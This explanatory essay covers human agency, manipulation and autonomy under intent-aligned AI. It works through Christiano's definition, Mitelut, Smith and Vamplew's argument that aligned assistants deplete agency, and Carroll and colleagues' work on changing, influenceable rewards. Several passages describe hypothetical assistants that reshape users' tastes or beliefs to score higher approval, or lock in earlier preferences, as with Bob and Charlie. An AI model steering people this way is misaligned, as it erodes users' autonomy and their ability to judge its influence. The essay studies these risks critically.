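# Human agency, manipulation and autonomy under aligned AI

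## What intent alignment, agency and autonomy mean

Human agency under aligned AI is a topic in moral philosophy and in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep powerful AI systems from doing harm. It concerns whether systems that try to do what their users want can still leave people with less control over what they believe, want and choose. Much writing on AI risk deals with systems that pursue aims of their own, or that some people use against others. Here the worry is about how a system's help affects the user over months and years. Much of the topic's vocabulary comes from philosophical work on autonomy, which goes back to Kant and Mill, and from more recent work on manipulation.

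Suppose Ruth asks an AI assistant every Saturday what to read next. It picks the book she is most likely to approve of, explains the choice, and is nearly always right. In January she reads naval history, some poetry and an occasional detective novel. The detective novels please her slightly more reliably than the rest, so the assistant recommends more of them, and she comes to like them more. By December she reads nothing else. She could still borrow a naval history from the library, but it no longer occurs to her to do so. The assistant has never deceived her and has met every request, and she gives the year's reading the highest rating.

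Perhaps she lost nothing. Tastes also narrow without software, and someone who enjoys every book she opens has little to complain about. Or perhaps she lost the habit of considering other things, which she never asked the assistant to protect, and with it some of her say over what kind of reader she is. The everyday words "control" and "choice" are too vague to settle the question.

### Intent alignment

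Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed in 2018 to call an AI system aligned with a person when it is trying to do what that person wants it to do. He restated the idea under the name intent alignment in an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research. Because the definition depends on what the system is trying to do, an assistant that goes out for apples because it believes its employer likes them is still aligned, even if the employer prefers oranges. Better information would make the assistant more helpful but not more aligned. Christiano treated moral and psychological mistakes the same way, so an assistant that misjudges what a year of detective novels will do to Ruth could be intent-aligned throughout. He also acknowledged that "what the person wants" is even less clear than "trying", and he counted clarifying it as part of the alignment problem.

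An intent-aligned assistant tries to do what the user means, even when that differs from what the user literally says. If Ruth types "get me the newest one by last week's author", and the newest edition is a Danish translation, an assistant that follows her words literally will order it, while an intent-aligned one will try to get her the author's latest novel in a language she reads.

It also differs from doing what is good for her. The assistant might conclude that poetry would do Ruth more good and quietly drop detective novels from its suggestions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on paternalism suggests that one party acts paternalistically towards another when it interferes with their liberty or autonomy, without their consent, and only because it believes that doing so will promote their welfare, interests or values. Withholding information that the person has a right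 to counts as interference. Quietly removing the novels plausibly meets all of these conditions, and Ruth doesn't want the assistant to do it. Anyone who wants assistants to protect their users' agency needs to explain how that protection differs from paternalism.

There is a subtler difference between what a person wants the system to do and what the person wants in general. *What term do people use for the definition of alignment*, a question posted to the Alignment Forum, illustrates it with an employer who wants an employee to do certain work tasks. The employer also wants their own parents to be well looked after, but does not intend the employee to see to it. Similarly, Ruth may want in general to be widely read, but she asked only for a good book. An assistant can try wholeheartedly to find her one and leave the larger goal alone, much as a decent employee would.

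Ruth's assistant may not even be intent-aligned. It is if it seeks her approval because she wants it to please her, but not if it seeks high marks for their own sake and would keep doing so whatever she wanted. Its behavior over the year would be exactly the same in both cases.

### Agency and autonomy

In its most basic philosophical sense, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* gives as a starting point, agency is the capacity to act, or the exercise of that capacity. Ruth has as much of it in December as she had in January. Researchers who worry about AI need a fuller notion. *Agency Foundations* (catubc, 2023), a short entry on the forum LessWrong, adds the idea of being an effective actor in the world and connects it to how AI systems may deplete or increase human control. In this fuller sense, human agency is a person's or group's ability to form goals, choose among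 real options and bring about what they chose. An option is real, roughly, if the person knows of it or could easily find out about it, and could take it without unbearable hardship or loss.

Autonomy is the condition in which a person's beliefs, values and choices are their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes it from freedom, which concerns the ability to act on one's desires, unhindered and perhaps with the means to make them effective. Autonomy concerns whether the desires themselves are independent and authentic. Philosophers commonly require some competence, such as rational thought and self-control, and some form of authenticity, often the capacity to reflect on one's desires and endorse them. They disagree about what makes a desire one's own, and that disagreement carries over into their theories of manipulation.

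The same entry makes two further distinctions. The first is between basic autonomy, the status of a responsible adult who can speak for herself, which nearly everyone has, and ideal autonomy, complete freedom from distorting influence, which may belong to nobody. The second is between autonomy in general and autonomy in one part of life. An addicted smoker is autonomous in general but, on some views, lacks control over smoking. Similarly, the question about Ruth's reading assistant is whether her taste in books is still her own, not whether she has lost her autonomy altogether.

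A person can have autonomy with hardly any agency. For example, a dissident in solitary confinement who worked out her convictions for herself, and would act on them if released, can bring about almost nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) points out that governing oneself does not guarantee a wider range of options.

The reverse case is the heir to a rich sect whose teachers raised him so that he cannot question its doctrine. He has a good deal of agency, since he has money and staff, sets himself projects, chooses between them and finishes what he starts. But *Personal Autonomy* describes one family of theories on which a person indoctrinated in this way is, in effect, governed by his "programmers". A strict coherentist, who takes autonomy to be harmony between a person's motives and their own higher-order attitudes, would disagree. On that view,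 the origin of those attitudes is irrelevant, so an heir who fully endorses his motives governs himself. Ruth's year raises a mild version of the same dispute, because in December she endorses every detective novel she reads.

### Four ways to lose control

Giving someone false beliefs is the most familiar way to reduce their control. If the assistant told Ruth that the library had closed its history section, she would be choosing based on a false belief. A rule of truthfulness forbids that lie, but it does not prevent every false belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) raises this worry about nudges, which are subtle, non-coercive influences meant to get people to choose better. Even a nudge that only informs might manipulate by presenting some information and not other information. Nutrition labels, for example, may tilt shoppers towards health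 and away from taste. Wording matters too. Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more often when told that 90% survive it than when told that 10% die. Similarly, an assistant that shows Ruth accurate reviews of only detective novels could leave her thinking that little else worth reading came out this year.

An assistant can also reshape a person's preferences without saying anything false. *Agency engineering*, a forum post about AI systems aligned to human intent, describes a "boiling frog" condition in which people feel in control of their actions even though another agent has engineered or selected many of their goals, so that choosing how to reach those goals means little. Ruth's case is milder, since nobody set out to make her a reader of detective novels. It is still hard to assess, because Ruth is the person best placed to judge the change, and the change altered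 the taste she judges with. A change of taste also isn't a loss merely because someone else caused it, since good teachers change their students' tastes too.

A person's options can shrink while their beliefs and tastes stay the same. The assistant might offer Ruth three titles where a shelf offered three hundred, but she can still go to the shelf. She can't do that if the bookshop in her street closes because its customers now order whatever their assistants recommend. Many users together cause that kind of loss, and examining any single conversation with an assistant would not reveal it.

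People can also delegate decisions. Ruth may tell the assistant to stop asking and just order something each week. Delegation is often a good use of agency. People hand their taxes to accountants, for example, to have time for other things. It becomes a problem when the person can no longer take the decision back, perhaps because they have lost the skill or because other arrangements have come to depend on the delegation.

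False beliefs and reshaped preferences bear mainly on autonomy, and shrinking options and delegation mainly on agency, though the division is rough. An option that Ruth wrongly believes to be closed is as good as closed. What the whole debate is about is agency loss: a lasting reduction in human agency, whether or not the person notices or objects. "Lasting" excludes the week on holiday when somebody else picks the restaurants. A workable check is whether Ruth could resume her old range of reading next month at modest cost if she took it into her head to do so. (Researchers who search real chat logs for such effects use a narrower measure, disempowerment potential, which rests on what the conversation itself shows.)

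### Manipulation and agency loss come apart

Manipulation is influence on beliefs, feelings or choices that wrongly gets around or exploits a person's judgement. Philosophers dispute the exact definition, but they typically contrast manipulation with both coercion and rational persuasion, which is open influence by reasons and evidence that the person can weigh. Joseph Raz, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation, held that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone and instead "perverts the way that person reaches decisions".

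If Raz is right, manipulation can occur without any agency loss. Suppose Ruth's nephew makes her feel guilty until she buys his bad novel. He has manipulated her, but every other book in the shop was available to her throughout, and afterwards she is as free as she was before.

An honest adviser can reduce someone's agency without manipulating them. For example, a careers counsellor might accurately explain to a sixteen-year-old why dropping mathematics makes sense given what the student likes, with reasons the student can check. The student weighs these reasons and agrees, and two years later no longer qualifies for engineering degrees. The student has lost agency through rational persuasion, but the advice may still have been good. People also close off options when they marry, take out a mortgage or practise the violin for six hours a day. So agency loss, unlike manipulation, is not bad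 by definition. Someone who shows that an assistant narrows its users' options still has to show that the narrowing is bad, or that the users did not properly choose it.

The two can also coincide. One tactic on the encyclopedia's list of candidate manipulations is making a person doubt her own judgement so that she relies on the manipulator's advice. If the doubt persists, she stays dependent on that advice. A test for deceit alone would catch some of these cases but miss the careers counsellor.

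### Choice over time, and training on approval

Researchers often make such arguments exact with a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of choice over time. An MDP consists of states, actions, the probability that an action taken in one state leads to another, and a numerical reward for each step. The next state depends only on the present state and the action. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. The time horizon is the number of steps over which the rewards count.

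Ruth's Saturdays can be modelled as a small MDP. She is either curious or settled. The assistant recommends either something varied or another detective novel, and the reward is her mark out of ten for the book.

| Ruth's state | Varied book | Detective novel |
|---|---|---|
| Curious | Mark of 7; she stays curious | Mark of 6; half the time she is settled by next Saturday |
| Settled | Mark of 2; she stays settled | Mark of 10; she stays settled |

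If Ruth starts out curious and the assistant plans for only one Saturday, its best choice is a varied book, which earns 7, while a detective novel earns 6. If it plans for two Saturdays, varied books on both earn 14. Opening with a detective novel earns 6 on the first Saturday. On the second, Ruth is settled half the time and another detective novel earns 10; otherwise she is curious and a varied book earns 7. The second Saturday therefore averages 8.5 and the total is 14.5, so the best policy now opens with the detective novel. The extra half point comes entirely from changing Ruth. This is an influence incentive, meaning that the system scores better on its objective by changing the person it serves. Adding these scores also means assuming that a 10 from settled Ruth and a 7 from curious Ruth belong on one scale, which is a large assumption.

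Rewards for real assistants are more complicated. Developers first train a language model to predict text. They then ask people to compare pairs of answers, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher with the reward model, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original. The reward is therefore predicted approval, though developers also mix in scores from other AI models and from automatic checks, such as whether a piece of code runs. In the basic version, each score covers a single answer, so the horizon is one. At that horizon, Ruth's assistant would have kept her reading varied. The horizon lengthens when developers reward whole conversations, or reward the assistant when users return the following week.

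Training a system on approval does not by itself determine what the system is trying to do. Christiano warned against inferring a system's motives from its training objective. He compared training to evolution, which selected humans for reproductive fitness without making humans want fitness. An assistant trained on approval might be aiming at approval, at what Ruth wants, or at something else that happened to earn approval during training.

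There are five competing views of cases like Ruth's. Some people argue that alignment to intent by itself erodes human agency. Others argue that a system that can change people's preferences has no neutral set of preferences to serve. Defenders of alignment reply that a properly aligned system would already protect agency, because people want to keep it. A fourth group would make human power itself the objective. A fifth focuses on whole societies rather than single users, since a society could lose control even while every member gets excellent service. These groups disagree about what manipulation is, whether anyone can define it precisely enough to test for it, whether people notice when a system is influencing them, and whether training on approval rewards the loss of agency.

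## The argument that intent-aligned systems deplete agency

Catalin Mitelut, Ben Smith and Peter Vamplew argue that an AI system can be truthful, do what its users intend, and still leave them less and less able to run their own lives. They first argued this in a 2023 preprint, which they revised for *Position* (2024), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. The assistant that turned Ruth into a reader of detective novels would have this effect if she consulted it about most of her life, not only about books.

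The preprint's abstract calls for separating agency from a system's other objectives, explicitly and in advance. The abstract of the ICML version softens this and suggests only that the separation may be necessary. But the ICML introduction still claims that intent-aligned systems converge on the loss of human agency "by design rather than by accident". This is a claim about what such systems tend towards in general, so a few examples are not enough to establish it.

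### From intent to lost agency

The argument begins with a claim that hardly anyone would dispute, which is that intent has causes. Definitions of alignment usually treat a person's judgement as the fixed standard for measuring the system. In a graph with arrows running from causes to effects, that judgement would be a cause with no arrows leading into it. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew add arrows to it from influences such as biology, upbringing and other people.

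An AI system can be one of those causes, even without deceit or any plan to influence the user. A recommendation affects what Ruth tries, what she tries affects what she likes, and what she likes affects the next recommendation. Once this loop exists, her approval is partly a product of the system it is supposed to check.

The next premise is that simpler and more predictable people are easier to satisfy. Suppose Ruth's mood each Saturday is equally likely to favour any of four kinds of book, and the assistant can't tell which. Whatever it recommends, it will be right about one week in four. If she only ever wants detective novels, it can be right every week. So an assistant that is rewarded for satisfying her over a long period gains by simplifying her tastes, if it can. The paper's illustration is a mouse in a small grid world, where some squares hold food, one holds social contact, one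 holds danger and one is unknown. An extremely capable AI that optimises the mouse's rewards removes the danger and other squares too, until the world contains little beyond what the mouse needs to survive.

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, in *Position*, connect this premise to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. They expect developers to give AI systems increasingly complex problems to optimise, and think the loss of human control will become the best solution to those problems.

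The argument depends mostly on this premise, which is also its least secure. The assistant could raise its success rate from 25% to 100% by asking Ruth what she is in the mood for. Learning more about her improves the score just as making her simpler does, so the pressure to simplify her depends on which is easier. More capable systems will presumably be better at both. Changing the person may sometimes be easier, especially when what they want is expensive or impossible to provide, but the argument requires evidence that such cases predominate.

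The premise also depends on how far ahead the system plans and what its goal is. In the model of Ruth's Saturdays, the assistant gained from settling her taste only if it looked beyond the first week. Christiano's intent-aligned assistant is trying to do what Ruth wants, whereas the preprint's formal definition has the system maximise expected value given human intent, which is closer to pursuing a high score. A system that pursues high scores from Ruth has a reason to change how she gives them. It is less clear that a system trying to help her has such a reason, and defenders of alignment reply that it would respect her wish to keep her agency along with her other wishes.

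The preprint also links prediction to power more directly, claiming that being able to predict what people will do reduces their power over their world. This is true of poker players, but less so of an official whom everybody expects to refuse bribes, since her predictability saves her from being pestered with them. Someone who picked books by rolling dice would be very hard to predict, yet would have no more control over their reading than Ruth has. Whether prediction reduces a person's power depends on what the predictor can do with it, and on whether the person could act differently if they saw a reason to.

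### Feeling in control

The argument also needs the premise that people don't reliably notice when they lose control. If they did, they would complain, and an intent-aligned system would presumably respond.

Psychologists use the term "sense of agency" for the feeling of causing one's own actions and their effects. Mitelut and his co-authors distinguish this feeling from actually being a cause. They suggest that people evolved the feeling as a proxy for real control, and that the proxy worked well enough because what people intended and what was good for them were fairly closely connected for most of human history. An AI system could break that connection while leaving the feeling intact.

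The feeling can be wrong. In an experiment that Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley published in 1999, a participant and a second person, who was secretly working for the researchers, together moved a computer cursor over pictures of small objects. On some trials the second person forced the cursor to stop at a particular object. Participants who had heard that object's name through headphones shortly before the stop felt more strongly that they had intended it. This is good evidence that people can mistake someone else's action for their own. But the researchers had designed the situation to be ambiguous, and the mistake concerned a few seconds of hand movement. Ruth has a year to notice what she is reading, and she has friends who might comment on the neglected naval histories on her shelf.

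The preprint also draws on neuroscientific evidence that researchers may be able to decode choices before people are aware of making them. In the best-known work, from the early 1980s, Benjamin Libet asked people to flex a wrist whenever they felt like it and to report, using a fast-moving clock, when they first felt the urge. A slow build-up of electrical activity in the brain, called the readiness potential, began roughly half a second before the movement, while the reported urge came about 200 milliseconds before it. In 2008, Chun Siong Soon and colleagues used brain scans to predict which of two buttons people would press, several seconds before they reported deciding. In 2011, Itzhak Fried and colleagues recorded from individual neurons in epilepsy patients and predicted an impending decision to move with over 80% accuracy about 700 milliseconds before the patients reported the urge.

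I wouldn't rest much on these results.

The button-press predictions were right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The readiness potential may not reflect a decision. In 2012, Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene modelled it as random fluctuation in brain activity that triggers a movement when it crosses a threshold. Researchers align their recordings to the moment of movement and average backwards, so they always find a rise leading up to the threshold, even though nothing was settled when the rise began. In 2019, Uri Maoz and colleagues found that the readiness potential preceded arbitrary choices but was largely absent when people deliberated about which charity should receive a donation. Choices about charities are much closer than wrist movements to the goals and values at issue here.

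Better instruments could improve the predictions. The preprint reports that the number of neurons researchers could record at once doubled about every 7.4 years from the 1950s to the 2010s, and has since reached a million in mice, sampled about twice a second. It suggests that recording 1% of the neurons in the human cortex, or far fewer, could bring major advances in decoding human action. But a choice can have earlier causes in the chooser's own brain without anyone else controlling it. An assistant with a year of Ruth's conversations and ratings also doesn't need brain recordings. The case for the premise would be just as strong without the neuroscience, and somewhat easier to defend.

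People's own reports are also mixed. In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the researcher Benjamin Boudreaux feels that AI has increased his agency, because he can now write apps and build simulations, which he never expected to be able to do. He also worries that he will tend to accept whatever a model gives him, so he sets out his own ideas before asking it anything, and he sometimes treats the smoothness of a recommendation as a warning. He is only one user, and an unusually watchful one, but his account suggests that a person can gain agency in one respect while risking it in another, and can take precautions without having felt any loss.

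### Putting a number on agency

The preprint offers a formula for deciding whether an action preserves someone's agency. It takes agency to be a forward-looking ability to select goals that serve one's well-being, with the means to pursue them and without domination by others, an idea it draws from the philosopher Philip Pettit and the economist Amartya Sen. A person has a set of goals g₁, g₂ and so on up to g_k. A function f gives the amount that each goal contributes to the person's agency at time t, and total agency is the sum:

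F_t = f(g₁, t) + f(g₂, t) + … + f(g_k, t)

To judge an action, the system works out what each goal will be worth afterwards, multiplies each value by a factor U, and adds up the results. U is 1 for any goal whose value holds steady or rises. For a goal whose value falls, U is zeta (ζ), a number the designer chooses. A negative zeta turns that goal's remaining value into a penalty. The preprint allows zeta to go as low as minus infinity, which is meant to forbid any loss of options.

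Suppose Ruth has two goals, reading widely and reading for pleasure, each worth 10, so her agency starts at 20. The designer sets zeta at −5 and lets the assistant act only if the resulting score is at least 20. A plan to recommend more detective novels would raise reading for pleasure to 25 and cut reading widely to 2. It scores 25 + (−5 × 2) = 15, so the assistant refuses it, as the rule is meant to ensure.

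If the plan instead destroys the goal of reading widely, the goal's value falls to 0, the penalty is −5 × 0 = 0, and the score is 25, so the assistant accepts the plan. The formula also penalises small losses too heavily. Cutting the goal from 10 to 9 scores 25 − 45 = −20, which is much worse than cutting it to 2. As the preprint writes it, the formula bases the penalty on how much of the goal's value is left, when it should use how much is lost.

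| Reading widely falls from 10 to | Score under the preprint's formula | Score with a penalty of 5 for each point lost |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | −20 (refuse) | 29 (accept) |
| 2 | 15 (refuse) | −13 (refuse) |
| 0 | 25 (accept) | −25 (refuse) |

The right-hand column shows one simple repair: add up the new values at face value, then subtract 5 for each point that any goal has lost. Setting zeta to minus infinity would not repair the original, because minus infinity times zero has no defined value, and the complete loss of a goal is the case where the designer most needs an answer. (The preprint also writes the combined objective as something to minimise. Taken literally, that would select the action with the least reward and the least agency, so the signs need reversing.)

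The flaw is easy to fix, so it doesn't count for much against the underlying idea, but other difficulties would remain. Somebody has to decide what counts as one goal. If the designer lists naval history, poetry and biography separately, and each goal is worth 10, the penalty for losing wide reading is three times what it would be under a single heading. Somebody also has to compute the values of f, which the paper describes as challenging. And the formula penalises every loss alike, including the loss of a goal that the person has thought about and gladly given up. A violinist who drops tennis to practise more would incur the same penalty as Ruth.

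The formula extends to everyone an action affects by adding the scores across people, so one person's gain can outweigh another's loss. If reading for pleasure is Ruth's goal and reading widely is her neighbour's, an action that raises Ruth's goal from 10 to 31 and cuts the neighbour's from 10 to 2 scores 31 − 10 = 21 and passes. A designer who thinks nobody should lose agency for someone else's benefit would have to check each person's score separately.

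### Three simulations

The preprint also reports three simulations in which an AI recommends actions to a simulated human who has four options. One always gives a reward of 1, another gives 4 a quarter of the time, another gives 10 a tenth of the time, and the last gives 100 once in a hundred tries. The average reward is 1 for all four, so no way of choosing between them beats any other in the long run. The AI uses temporal-difference learning, a method that repeatedly adjusts its estimate of an option's value based on the rewards that follow.

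In the first simulation, the value of each option stayed fixed. The AI recommended the four options, in the order given above, 23%, 28%, 31% and 18% of the time, so the human kept a real range of choices. In the second, these values drifted at random to represent gradual changes in the world or in the human, and the human still kept a range of choices.

The third simulation adds influence by raising an option's value by 1/200 of the size of the random drift each time the AI recommends it. Over runs of 10,000 steps, one option came to dominate and supplied nearly all of the reward. The total reward was much larger than without the AI. The paper describes the AI in these runs as perfectly representing the human's values and intentions and having no further aims of its own.

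Even a push that small can matter over time, because it always acts in the same direction while random changes partly cancel out. If the push is 1 unit per step, the random change is typically 200 units per step, up or down. After n steps, a push that always lands on the same option adds up to n units, while the random changes will typically have moved the option's value by about 200 × √n units. The two are equal when √n = 200, after 40,000 steps.

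| Steps | Total push | Typical random drift |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 2,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| 160,000 | 160,000 | 80,000 |

At 10,000 steps, the push has contributed at most half as much as chance. By this calculation, it should not have been able to take over a typical run by itself.

A few things might account for the gap. The "size" of the random changes may mean the full width of the range they are drawn from. If each change is drawn evenly from that range and the push is 1/200 of its width, the typical random change is only about 58 times the push, and the push catches up after roughly 3,300 steps. Averaging could also matter, because some of the paper's results are averages over 100 runs. This shrinks the random part tenfold, to about 2,000 units, and leaves the push at up to 10,000, so the effect would be obvious in the average even if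 it were hard to see in most single runs. Feedback helps too, since the AI tends to recommend whichever option is already ahead, so the push widens leads that chance has created. But it can't widen any lead by more than 10,000 units in 10,000 steps, and chance alone will typically separate two options by more than that. The result therefore seems to depend on details such as how the noise was scaled and how sharply the simulated human prefers the higher-valued option.

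Another version used a static AI, which keeps its knowledge of the human's original values and never updates it. Other researchers had proposed freezing a recommender's model of its users in this way to deal with polarising content. The results were similar, which makes sense because a static AI keeps recommending whatever looked best at the start, and so keeps pushing the human towards the same option. Freezing the AI's model of the human changes what the AI aims at but doesn't remove the effect of its recommendations.

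Another variant of the simulation puts hard limits on how far values can move. This would stop any option from growing forever, but whether it would preserve choice depends on how far apart the limits are. With the push at 1/200 of the typical random change, it starts to outweigh chance over distances of about 100 times the size of that change. If the limits are much closer together than that, chance keeps reshuffling the options and the push hardly matters. If they are much further apart, a recommended option will eventually spend most of its time near its upper limit.

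The more important question is how far the simulation's feedback rule builds in the conclusion. Under this rule, recommending an option makes it more valuable, and more valuable options get more recommendations. Given enough time and nothing to counteract it, such a rule will tend to concentrate choices whatever the AI is trying to do. If the simulation had included boredom, with each recommended choice also lowering the option's value by 2 units, the net effect would have been a loss of 1 unit per step, and the favourite would have kept losing ground to the others. People sometimes come to love what they repeat and sometimes tire of it. The simulation assumes they come to love it, and only studies of real users could show how often that happens.

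The simulation also tests only part of the argument. The premise about simpler people concerns what an AI would gain by changing them, but the simulated AI never discovers that influencing people benefits it and then acts on that discovery. The programmers built the influence into every recommendation as a side effect. So the simulation supports a more modest claim, that small influences in the same direction can add up over a long time even when the adviser is well informed and has no ulterior aims. I find that claim quite plausible, and it would be worrying even without the stronger one.

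It is also unclear that the simulated human has lost agency. At the end of a run, the human can still take any of the four options. The AI has made one of them better without making the others worse, so preferring it is reasonable. If f stands for the value of each option, every push would satisfy the preprint's own formula, because the AI raises the value of one goal and lowers none. The simulation measures how concentrated the human's choices become. That concentration would amount to agency loss if the neglected options later disappeared or the human forgot how to take them, as Ruth seems to have forgotten the naval histories, but the simulation includes neither process.

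### Making agency a separate objective

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew conclude that AI systems should compute their effects on human agency separately and give those effects priority. They accept that an intent-aligned system might learn that people value their agency, but they worry that it would treat agency as one value among many and keep trading it for others that are easier to satisfy. In the ICML version, Mitelut and colleagues write that a safe system should break down its outputs and evaluate both their immediate usefulness and their later effects on agency.

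The preprint's combined objective doesn't quite give agency priority, because it computes the agency score and the reward separately but then adds them together. In the two-goal example, the assistant refused the plan that scored 15 against a starting score of 20. If that plan also brings 6 points of extra reward, its total is 21 and the assistant accepts it. A designer could give agency priority by having the system discard every action that lowers the agency score and choose the most rewarding of the rest. But that rule would be very strict, since almost any commitment closes off some options. An assistant that followed it might refuse to help Ruth with a mortgage application.

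The preprint describes agency as an objective that does not compete with reward, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of its argument. If the two never competed, no system would gain by reducing anyone's agency, and agency would not need protecting.

"Intent-aligned AI Systems Deplete Human Agency" argues that AI systems, rather than humans, must increasingly judge whether agency has gone up or down, because people can lose agency without noticing. Mitelut has gone further and recommended removing live human feedback from safety evaluations as far as possible. This follows from the premise that human judgement is easy to shape. But it also means that Ruth would no longer have the final say on whether her own agency had been respected, which seems at odds with the aim of protecting it. If the system's idea of agency were slightly wrong, her objections would not count as evidence of the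 error. A less drastic option is for the system to report its estimate, for instance that her reading has narrowed from three kinds of book to one, and let her decide whether she minds. This relies on her judgement where Mitelut and his co-authors trust it least, but she would now know a fact she had previously overlooked.

Mitelut and his co-authors regard human agency as poorly understood, and say nobody yet knows how biological and social causes combine to produce it. Their formal analysis covers only goals aimed at well-being, and Mitelut has described the simulations as relatively trivial. He has nevertheless called the loss of agency guaranteed and argued that it puts humanity's existence at risk. The preprint's evidence does not support claims that strong. It does make a reasonable case that intent alignment leaves agency unprotected when a system plans far ahead, can easily change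 its users, and scores better for changing them.

In response, the preprint proposes a research field called agency foundations, with four initial topics. Benevolent game theory would study how a powerful, well-meaning agent should treat a weaker one. It could build on earlier work such as that of Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues, who in 2021 trained artificial agents to help others whose goals they did not know, by increasing the number of states those others could reach. A second topic, the algorithmic foundations of human rights, would look for ways to express protections for people in terms a machine can apply. The other two are interpretability research into how neural networks represent agency, and reinforcement learning from people's internal states.

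*In the Mirror*, a research proposal organised by Mitelut and Esben Kran, suggests using chess to study agency loss. It starts from recommender systems, whose continuous use creates feedback loops that, according to the proposal, few researchers have examined systematically. Chess is a practical choice because every move is recorded and a program can rate each one without relying on the player's own account. Researchers could give players a personalised adviser for some months, take it away, and compare the players' range of openings and the quality of their moves before and after. Players who used fewer openings but played them better might simply have learned something. The result would be much closer to the loss that Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew have in mind if players used fewer openings and could no longer find good moves in positions they once handled well.

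## The argument that changing preferences leave no neutral target

Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore those instructions and help her order fast food. An intent-aligned assistant tries to do what Alice wants, but she has wanted two incompatible things, and the definition of intent alignment leaves open which one counts.

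In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) use the example of Alice to argue that the problem comes from treating preferences as fixed. Developers usually train a system on a single reward function, a rule for scoring outcomes, and assume that it represents the person's preferences. When those preferences change, somebody has to decide which ones the system should pursue. Carroll and colleagues call the current approach ill-posed because it leaves that decision unmade. Their argument assumes less than the one Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew make. It requires only that people change and that an assistant can affect how, not that simpler people are easier to satisfy.

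The decision is harder when the assistant causes the change. Suppose developers trained Alice's assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and during training she was more satisfied when it soothed her health worries than when it constantly encouraged her to eat well. The assistant will then support her unhealthy eating. Alice ends up truly satisfied, though this outcome would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

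Some reversals involve no change of preference. If Alice's doctor has since withdrawn the diagnosis, she has the same values as before, and an assistant that kept refusing her would be mistaken about the facts. Or she may just be hungry. Carroll and colleagues would rather not count hunger or new information as changed preferences, but they doubt that current methods of learning what people want can tell the difference. They therefore use the term "cognitive state" for anything internal that affects how a person evaluates things, including beliefs and emotions.

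### Putting the person into the model

A dynamic-reward MDP is an MDP in which the way a person evaluates outcomes can change and the AI can affect that change. Besides world states and actions, it has a set of evaluative states of the person, each written θ. Each θ has a reward function R_θ, which scores any step from the point of view of the person in that state. The transition probabilities cover both the next world state and the next θ, so an action can change how the person judges later actions.

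Ruth's Saturdays fit this description, with curious and settled as her two evaluative states. The earlier calculation scored each week's reading by the state Ruth was in that week, then added up the marks. It could instead have used curious Ruth's marks to score the books that settled Ruth reads.

A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it maximises the expected total when R_θ scores every step, whatever the person is like by then:

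E[R_θ(step 1) + R_θ(step 2) + … + R_θ(step H)]

The best policy by curious Ruth's standard is a varied book every week, which she marks 7, for a total of 7H. The best policy by settled Ruth's standard is a detective novel every week, which she marks 10, for a total of 10H. No policy is best by both standards, so the model is normatively ambiguous, meaning that no single policy is optimal with respect to every evaluative state the person could reach. Two selves who differ over one minor recommendation can make a model ambiguous, so ambiguity alone doesn't mean that much is at stake.

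Carroll and colleagues argue that a modeller can't avoid the choice by treating θ as one more fact about the world and using a single reward function that takes it into account. Doing so, they say, either amounts to scoring each step by the person's current state, which is one contestable option among several, or leaves the modeller with the same choice as before.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

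Carroll and colleagues use the term "real-time reward" for an objective that scores each step by the person's current state. This seems fair because that is the person living through the step. They test it on the example of Bob. At each step, the AI can expose Bob to conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. Bob scores the exposure at −100 in his natural state and at 100 as a conspiracy theorist.

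If the AI influences Bob at each of H steps, the first step contributes −100 and the other H − 1 contribute 100 each, for a total of −100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2).

What inaction earns is less clear, because the paper's appendix points in two directions. One set of results fits a payoff of 0 per step for Bob. Another example, which Carroll and colleagues describe as mathematically identical, gives 10 per step. The conclusion is the same either way:

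| Steps (H) | Constant influence | Inaction at 0 per step | Inaction at 10 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 0 | 100 |

From the third step on, turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist is the best policy, although he objects at the outset.

A defender of real-time reward could accept this. If the numbers are right, perhaps Bob is better off, and if he isn't, natural Bob should have scored the first act much lower to reflect all the steps that would follow. Carroll and colleagues answer that converted Bob could then raise his own scores, natural Bob could lower his again, and the adjustments would never end.

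Another of their examples raises a stronger objection to real-time reward. A person has two evaluative states and prefers inaction in both. In the first, inaction scores 5 and influence 0; in the second, inaction scores 25 and influence 20. Influence moves the person into the second state, and inaction moves them back. Over ten steps, constant inaction scores 50. Influencing the person nine times and stopping on the tenth scores 0 + (8 × 20) + 25 = 185. Real-time reward therefore favours a policy that the person would reject at every moment, only because scores are higher in the second state. Someone who thinks the higher scores reflect greater happiness might still defend the policy, but would have to do so against the person's wishes in both states.

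### Why the original preferences are no escape

One remedy is to score everything by the preferences the person had at the start. This protects natural Bob, and it would keep giving curious Ruth varied books. But "the start" is only when somebody measured the preferences. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist by then, the highest-scoring policy keeps him one and draws him back if he later begins to doubt. This is called reward lock-in, where the system hinders a person's preferences from changing by continuing to serve the earlier ones.

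Charlie, another of the paper's characters, uses a therapy chatbot that learned his preferences while he still endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may keep encouraging those patterns even if he would eventually have questioned them. Measuring his preferences again every few months might not help, because he will tend to give the same answers if the chatbot has kept his preferences from changing.

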